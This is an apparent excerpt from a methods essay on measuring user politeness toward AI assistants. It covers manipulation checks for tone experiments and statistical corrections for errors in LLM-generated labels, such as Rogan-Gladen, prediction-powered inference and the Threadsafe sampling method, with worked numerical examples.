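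In the experiment by Alavi and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the polite version in nearly four out of five pairs, because it had labelled most of the original prompts non-polite. The shorter answers to polite prompts could therefore partly be a response to the model's own prose. The researchers repeated the analysis with labels from a psychological dictionary and again found that answers to polite prompts were about 15 tokens shorter. This is reassuring about the labels, but it doesn't separate the effect of polite wording from the effect of model-written wording.

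### A better test of tone

Researchers can find many of these problems with a *manipulation check*, in which people rate the versions to check whether they differ as intended. The raters shouldn't have written the versions. They should see the whole prompt, including any fixed instructions, and know that the recipient is an AI assistant. Each rater should see only one version of a request, because a direct comparison could make a small difference seem larger.

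The raters should also judge things that are meant to stay the same. These invented averages, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how the results might look:

| Question | Polite version | Rude version |
|---|---|---|
| How polite is the user to the assistant? | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| How clear is the task? | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| How strongly does the user criticise earlier work? | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| How strongly does the user ask for a short answer? | 2.1 | 5.6 |

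The rude version is clearly ruder, and the task is equally clear in both. But a study of answer length couldn't use this pair, because the rude version also includes a request for a shorter answer. The check establishes only perceived politeness, one of the four meanings of "polite". It doesn't show how a message affects the model.

A *length-matched control* tests whether any extra sentence would have the same effect. Researchers could begin the neutral prompt with "The question below has four options, one of which is correct," which has 11 words, the same as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" The 2026 rerun needed such a control because GPT-4o did about two points better with both very polite and very rude prompts than with neutral ones, and only the neutral ones had no opening phrase.

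Finally, each level needs several wordings, since a single rude phrase may have an effect that other rude phrases don't share. Suppose *s* is the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across wordings of the same tone, and researchers use *k* wordings for each of two tones. The uncertainty that the choice of wordings adds to the difference between the tones is then:

standard error = s × √(2 ÷ k)

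If *s*, the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings of the same tone, is 2 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between two tones is 2.8 points with one wording per tone and 0.9 with ten. More questions or repeated runs won't reduce this error. The true value of *s* could be much larger, since Kumar and Dobariya cite research in which small changes in formatting and wording moved accuracy by up to 76 points on some tests.

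Yin and colleagues, however, found it extremely difficult to write diverse prompts that still matched their finely graded levels of politeness. Two or three clearly separate levels with many wordings each would probably be more useful than eight levels with one wording each.

### What experiments can't show about real users

Experimenters choose how many rude messages to send, so their results can't show how many users are rude. They also tend to test extremes of tone. If the labels that Shao and colleagues report for Claude.ai are even roughly right, bluntness is common and rudeness is rare, so comparing "Fix the bug." with "Please fix the bug." would be more relevant to ordinary use than comparing flattery with threats.

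Real users also choose when to be rude and which model to be rude to. Zeng and colleagues found that attempts to break a model's rules were concentrated in users' first messages, while insults and threats built up during a conversation. A frustrated user may calm down after a good answer, but a script sends its next message whatever the answer was. Guey and colleagues, for example, sent all five messages even when the assistant had already withdrawn from the conversation.

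Researchers can make experiments more realistic by starting with real conversations. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) rewrote one message from a real participant and kept the earlier conversation and the game board unchanged. When a request to evaluate a possible move became a request for the solution, the share of replies that gave the correct answer rose from 46% to 94%.

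That experiment changed the participant's request rather than its politeness, but the same method would work for tone. Researchers could take the message "You keep missing the null case", keep the failed attempts that led to it, and add or remove an insult without changing the complaint. They would still need people to check the rewritten messages.

How much rudeness matters in practice depends on how common it is as well as on the size of its effect, and these experiments can estimate only the effect. If an insult lowered a model's success rate by five percentage points and 1% of messages contained one, insults would lower the overall success rate by only 0.05 points. If 10% of messages contained one, the overall rate would fall by 0.5 points. To find out how common insults are, researchers still have to label real messages.

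## What label errors do to conclusions and how to correct them

Some labels on real messages will be wrong. An analyst who knows how often the labeller makes each kind of mistake can correct the count of polite messages. Correcting a trend or a comparison is harder, because the analyst also needs to know whether the error rates differ between the periods or groups being compared.

### Correcting a count

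The correction needs two error rates. *Sensitivity* is another name for recall, the share of rude messages that the labeller flags. *Specificity* is the share of non-rude messages that it leaves unflagged. The flagged messages are a mixture of rude ones and false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

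Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to verdicts from language models.

In the Claude.ai data from Shao and colleagues, the model labelled 0.9% of conversations rude. Nobody has published its error rates on those conversations, so the rates here are hypothetical. If specificity is 99.2% and sensitivity is 80%, the true rate is:

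(0.009 + 0.992 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.992 − 1) = 0.001 ÷ 0.792 ≈ 0.13%

Out of 10,000 conversations, the model would flag 90 as rude, and about 80 of those would be false alarms. About 13 conversations would actually be rude, a seventh of the reported figure.

The result depends heavily on specificity:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate, with 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.00% |
| 99.5% | 0.50% |
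| 99.2% | 0.13% |
| 99.0% | −0.13% |

The negative rate in the last row means that the assumed specificity of 99.0% doesn't fit the data, because a labeller with that specificity would flag about 1% of conversations even if nobody was rude. Sensitivity matters much less, since lowering it from 80% to 60% only raises the 0.13% estimate to 0.17%.

Specificity is hard to measure this precisely. If people checked 1,000 non-rude conversations and the model had correctly labeled 99.2% of them, the standard error of the specificity would be 0.28 percentage points. The corrected rate would then have a standard error of about 0.36 points, nearly three times the rate. Estimating specificity to within 0.1 points either way would take about 32,000 non-rude conversations.

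*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that the confidence interval Rogan and Gladen proposed performs poorly, and that several alternatives treat the error rates as known. Treating them as known would ignore most of the uncertainty for rare labels like "rude".

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how well the labeller separates rude messages from the rest. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails when the denominator is zero, because the labeller then flags rude and non-rude messages at the same rate. A small denominator makes the estimate less precise, since halving it roughly doubles the standard error.

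*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes another danger, that of using one set of error rates to compare two models. Suppose 1% of the messages to each of two assistants are rude, and the labeller's sensitivity is 80% for both. Its specificity is 99% for the first assistant but 97% for the second, whose users send more bug reports. The labeller will flag 1.8% of messages to the first and 3.8% of messages to the second. If the analyst corrects both figures with the first assistant's error rates, the estimates become 1.0% and 3.5%, and the false difference grows from 2.0 to 2.5 percentage points.

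### Correcting a trend

The same thing can happen to a trend. Yue and Vance prove that a labeller's version of a trend always splits into three parts:

labeller's trend = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true trend + structured false positives + structured true positives

The measured trend includes the true trend multiplied by the denominator from the prevalence formula. If the labeller's error rates are the same everywhere, this multiplier is the only distortion. With 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a true rise of one percentage point would appear as 0.75 points. Such errors can hide a trend, but they can't create or reverse one unless the labeller does worse than chance.

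The other two parts come from structured errors, whose rates change along the trend. In an example from Yue and Vance, 10% of comments are toxic at every level of a discussion, from the opening comment to the sixth reply down. A labeller catches 80% of the toxic comments. It also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless opening comments, and this error rate rises by one percentage point with each level. Its κ is 0.58, which many researchers would accept, yet its labels show toxicity rising by 0.9 percentage points per level.

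Something very similar happened with real news comments. According to the human labels, toxicity fell by 0.12 points per reply level. According to Claude Haiku 5.5, which over-flags "you", it rose by 0.93 points. The published figures imply roughly this breakdown:

| Part of Haiku's trend | Points per level |
|---|---|
| True trend, shrunk by a factor of 0.46 | −0.06 |
| Structured false positives | +0.95 |
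| Structured true positives | +0.04 |
| Total | +0.93 |

The usual correction divides the labeller's trend by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.46 here. This restores the true trend to its full size, but it also more than doubles the structured errors. After correction, Haiku's trend was a rise of 2.02 points per level, which is even further from the human result than the uncorrected trend.

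Yue and Vance simulated this correction for several kinds of trend, using many labellers and seven sets of comments. In 56% of 441 cases, it moved the estimate further from the human one, as it had with Haiku.

#### Why a high κ doesn't settle it

Cohen's κ can't rule out a false trend because it depends only on how many mistakes there are, not on where they fall. Yue and Vance calculated how far a labeller's mistakes could distort the trend if they all fell where they distort it most. If a labeller had a κ of 0.9 and flagged as many comments as the human majority, its labels could show anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

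These are worst cases, and real labellers with a higher κ usually distorted trends less. None with a κ of at least 0.6 reversed a trend. But κ was a poor guide for choosing among similar options. When Yue and Vance added eight labelled examples to Haiku's prompt, κ rose from 0.25 to 0.27, but the false rise grew by 0.29 points per level.

A more useful check looks for the trend among comments that people consider harmless. If the labeller's false positives occur at random, its flag rate should be flat there. Haiku's rose by 1.02 points per level, while a single human rater's rose by only 0.01. The same check works for politeness. Among the non-rude messages in the earlier example of 1,000, the model completed 60% of the tasks in those it had flagged and 80% in those it hadn't, and rudeness can't explain that gap because none of these messages were rude.

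### How often conclusions change

Baumann and colleagues estimated how often labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. For each of their 37 tasks, they repeatedly divided the texts into two groups, for example by the author's gender or by whether the text contained a keyword, and tested whether a label was more common in one group. They tested 2,361 such hypotheses with human labels and again with labels from 18 models. They counted a model's result as wrong if it showed a significant difference that the human labels didn't show, missed one that they did show, or reversed its direction.

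The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. For GPT-4o, the 31% is the average of a 26% error rate when the human labels showed no difference and a 36% error rate when they showed one. Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because a few labels can change a result that is close to the significance threshold, but errors were also common far from the threshold.

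These models are now old, and newer ones may do better on many of the tasks, but their errors can still change a study's conclusions. When Yue and Vance drew samples of 10,000 to 100,000 news comments, Haiku 5.5's labels led to a different conclusion about the trend than the human labels did in 70% to 100% of the samples.

Analysts can also get the result they want by trying different models and prompts. Baumann and colleagues found at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. This fell to 69.7% when they used only the seven best models. An analyst should choose the model and prompt in advance, or report the results from every combination.

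Baumann and colleagues also tried using 100 human labels and no model labels. This produced false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 38% for model labels without a statistical correction. They conclude that 100 human labels protect against false positives better than 100,000 model labels.

That is good advice for common labels, but a small sample produces few false positives partly because it rarely detects anything. If 1% of messages are rude, a sample of 100 will contain about one rude message, which is too few to study rudeness. Even with 1,000 human labels, about 20% of conclusions overall were wrong.

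### Combining model labels with human ratings

Analysts don't have to choose between a few human ratings and many model labels. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the human ratings to remove the model's bias and the model's labels to reduce the uncertainty. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give this formula for an average:

estimate = human average + λ × (model average on unrated messages − model average on rated messages)

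The bracket shows whether the rated sample is unusual. If the model flags more of the rated messages than of the others, the sample probably contains too many rude messages, so the formula lowers the estimate. λ (lambda) sets the size of this correction. The original version uses λ = 1, and setting λ = 0 leaves the model out. If the rated sample is random, the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, however bad the model is.

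#### A worked case

Suppose a model labels 10,000 messages and flags 14.5% as rude. People rate a random sample of 400 and call 5% rude. The model flagged all of those rude messages, plus another 9.5% of the sample that people don't consider rude. These are the same rates as in the 1,000-message example.

The model flags 14.5% of both the rated and the unrated messages, so the bracket is zero and the estimate is 5% for any λ. The choice of λ still affects the standard error, which is the square root of the estimate's variance.

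*Human ratings alone.* The variance of a yes-or-no label is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of yeses. Dividing by the number of ratings gives the variance of the average:

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) = 0.0109, or 1.09 points

*The untuned correction, λ = 1.* The estimate is now the model's average on the 9,600 unrated messages minus its average error on the 400 rated ones. The error is 1 for 9.5% of the rated messages and 0 for the rest. The variances of the two averages add up:

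√(0.095 × 0.905 ÷ 400 + 0.145 × 0.855 ÷ 9,600) = 0.0151, or 1.51 points

Adding 9,600 model labels makes the estimate less precise because the model's mistakes are more common than rudeness, which makes their rate harder to estimate from 400 ratings.

*The tuned correction.* The best λ depends on how closely the two sets of labels move together, which their *covariance* measures. For yes-or-no labels, this is the share of messages that both call rude minus the share expected by chance, or 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.145 = 0.04275. The variance of the model's labels is 0.145 × 0.855 = 0.12398. The formula from Angelopoulos and colleagues then gives:

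λ = 0.04275 ÷ ((1 + 400 ÷ 9,600) × 0.12398) ≈ 0.33

This is close to the model's precision (5 ÷ 14.5, or 34%), which makes sense because an extra flag is worth only about a third of an extra rude message. Tuning reduces the variance of a single human label, 0.0475, by λ × 0.04275:

√((0.0475 − 0.33 × 0.04275) ÷ 400) = 0.0091, or 0.91 points

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
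| Model labels alone | 14.5% | 0.35 points | 13.8% to 15.2% |
| Human ratings alone | 5% | 1.09 points | 2.9% to 7.1% |
| Untuned correction | 5% | 1.51 points | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| Tuned correction | 5% | 0.91 points | 3.2% to 6.8% |

The model labels alone give the narrowest interval, but it is far from the human rate. With tuning, the 400 ratings give about as much precision as 570 ratings would without model labels, a useful but modest gain from 10,000 model labels.

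The method can also correct the success rate on rude messages, which is the share of messages that are both rude and successful divided by the share that are rude. Both shares are averages, so the analyst can correct each one. In the 1,000-message example, the corrected shares would be about 3.9% and 5%, which gives the true success rate of 78%.

### Correcting every label

*Design-based supervised learning* is a related method for studying trends and differences between groups. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, calculate a corrected label for every message. For messages that people didn't rate, it is just a prediction based on the model's label and other information. For rated messages, it is:

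corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ chance of being rated

Suppose the model wrongly flags 25 late bug reports as rude, and each message has a 4% chance of a human rating. On average, people will rate one of the 25. If the prediction is the model's label, with 1 meaning rude, the rated message gets a corrected value of 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.04 = −24. The other 24 keep their incorrect label of 1, so the total is zero, which is the true number of rude messages among them.

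A politeness label of −24 makes no sense for a single message, but it cancels the errors where they occur. If the bug reports come late in conversations, the correction applies there, so users no longer seem to get ruder over time. The error-rate formula can't do this because it applies the same correction everywhere.

Label errors matter even when the model is accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the labels were 90% accurate, but the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

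This method works no matter how biased the model is, but the analyst must know each message's chance of being rated by a person, and that chance can't be zero. Having people check only the messages the model flagged doesn't meet this requirement, because the other messages have no chance of being rated. The Claude.ai study couldn't have used the method, because nobody could rate its private conversations.

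### Choosing which messages people rate

In the worked case, about 342 of the 400 ratings would go to messages that the model hadn't flagged, and none of those would be rude. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) describes *confidence-driven inference*, which uses ratings more efficiently. The model labels each text and then estimates the probability that its label is correct. As human ratings come in, software learns how these confidence scores relate to actual errors and sends people more of the texts that the model has probably mislabelled. The final estimate gives less weight to texts that were more likely to be chosen for rating, and the method tunes λ as before.

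The test used 5,480 requests from the Stanford Politeness Corpus, probably only the clear cases, to estimate how strongly hedges and words like "we" are associated with perceived politeness. GPT-4o labelled every request, and the methods that used human labels had 500 human labels. The confidence intervals were meant to contain the result from the full set of human labels 90% of the time.

| Method | Intervals that contained the full result: hedges | Intervals that contained the full result: "we" | What 500 human labels were worth: hedges | What 500 human labels were worth: "we" |
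|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 52% | 69% | | |
| Untuned correction | 89% | 94% | 416 | 460 |
| Confidence-driven inference | 95% | 94% | 650 | 2,097 |

The untuned correction again did worse than human labels alone, although for "we" the shortfall was well within the variation between trials. The gains from confidence-driven inference differed greatly between the two questions, even though both used the same politeness labels. An analyst therefore can't assume that a large gain on one question will carry over to another.

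Baumann and colleagues found that design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference both reduced false positives, but raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected labels. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance of errors on average.

The guarantee that a tuned correction is never worse than human labels alone applies to large samples, so this result need not contradict it. Gligorić and colleagues also acknowledge that misleading confidence scores can make their choice of texts worse than a random one. The comparison with uncorrected labels is a little unfair too, because those labels detect more real differences partly by declaring too many differences significant. It is still sensible to calculate the result from human ratings alone and check whether the correction narrows the interval.

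#### Threadsafe

Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, chooses comments for the specific trend that an analyst wants to measure. It has five steps:

1. The labeller and some cheaper classifiers score every comment.
2. People rate a small pilot sample, which uses 10% of the budget.
3. A statistical model learns to predict the human labels from the scores and from each comment's place in the discussion.
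4. People rate four more batches, and the statistical model updates after each one.
5. The analyst adds up the predictions and corrects them with the human ratings, weighting each rating by one over the comment's chance of selection.

In the four batches, a comment's chance of selection depends mainly on how much it could move the trend and how uncertain its label is. For a trend across reply levels, comments far from the average level can move it most. Uncertainty is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that people would call the comment toxic. A comment with a p of 50% is about five times as likely to be chosen as an equally influential one with a p of 1%. At least a tenth of each batch is chosen at random, so that people also see comments whose predictions are confident but wrong.

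Yue and Vance tested Threadsafe on comments that already had human labels, revealing each label only when the method selected that comment. Its 95% intervals contained the human trend about 95% of the time, even with only 250 ratings. With the same number of ratings, coverage for the tuned correction from *PPI++* fell as low as 55%, because random samples contained too few of the comments that mattered most. With 1,000 or more ratings, Threadsafe's intervals were typically three-quarters as wide as those from design-based supervised learning. Matching that width with random sampling would take nearly twice as many ratings.

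About 1,000 ratings were enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93 points per level, but even 8,000 were too few to distinguish the slight fall in the human labels from no trend.

Nobody has yet reported using Threadsafe on politeness, but the approach suits data in which rudeness is rare. To find out whether users get ruder during a conversation, an analyst could have people label mainly very early and very late messages, especially borderline complaints such as "You keep missing the null case."

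### What no correction repairs

All these methods move the estimate towards what the human raters would have said. If the raters measured the wrong thing, the corrected result will be wrong too. Suppose raters call 20% of messages rude when they imagine them as emails to a colleague, but only 5% when they know the recipient is an AI assistant. A perfect correction will give 20% or 5%, depending on which instructions the raters were given.

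Toxicity ratings show that context can matter this much. In Yue and Vance's data, the original raters saw each news comment on its own and called 7.2% of a set of replies toxic. Other raters who also saw the comment that each reply answered called only 1.2% of them toxic. More ratings of either kind would have made each percentage more precise but would not have removed the difference between them.

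Camuffo and colleagues advise against using model labels at all when experts disagree about a construct for good reasons. That seems too strict for politeness, because an analyst can repeat the correction under each definition of politeness. One estimate could count bare commands such as "Fix the bug" as rude, and another could count only insults. If the conclusion holds under both, the disagreement matters less.

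Even if every label is correct, a difference in task completion between rude and other messages doesn't show that rudeness caused it. Suppose a model completes 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, whatever the user's tone. If 60% of rude messages contain hard tasks, compared with 20% of other messages, the model will complete 66% of the tasks in rude messages and 82% in the rest. This 16-point gap comes entirely from task difficulty. To remove it, the analyst would have to compare tasks of equal difficulty or run an experiment.
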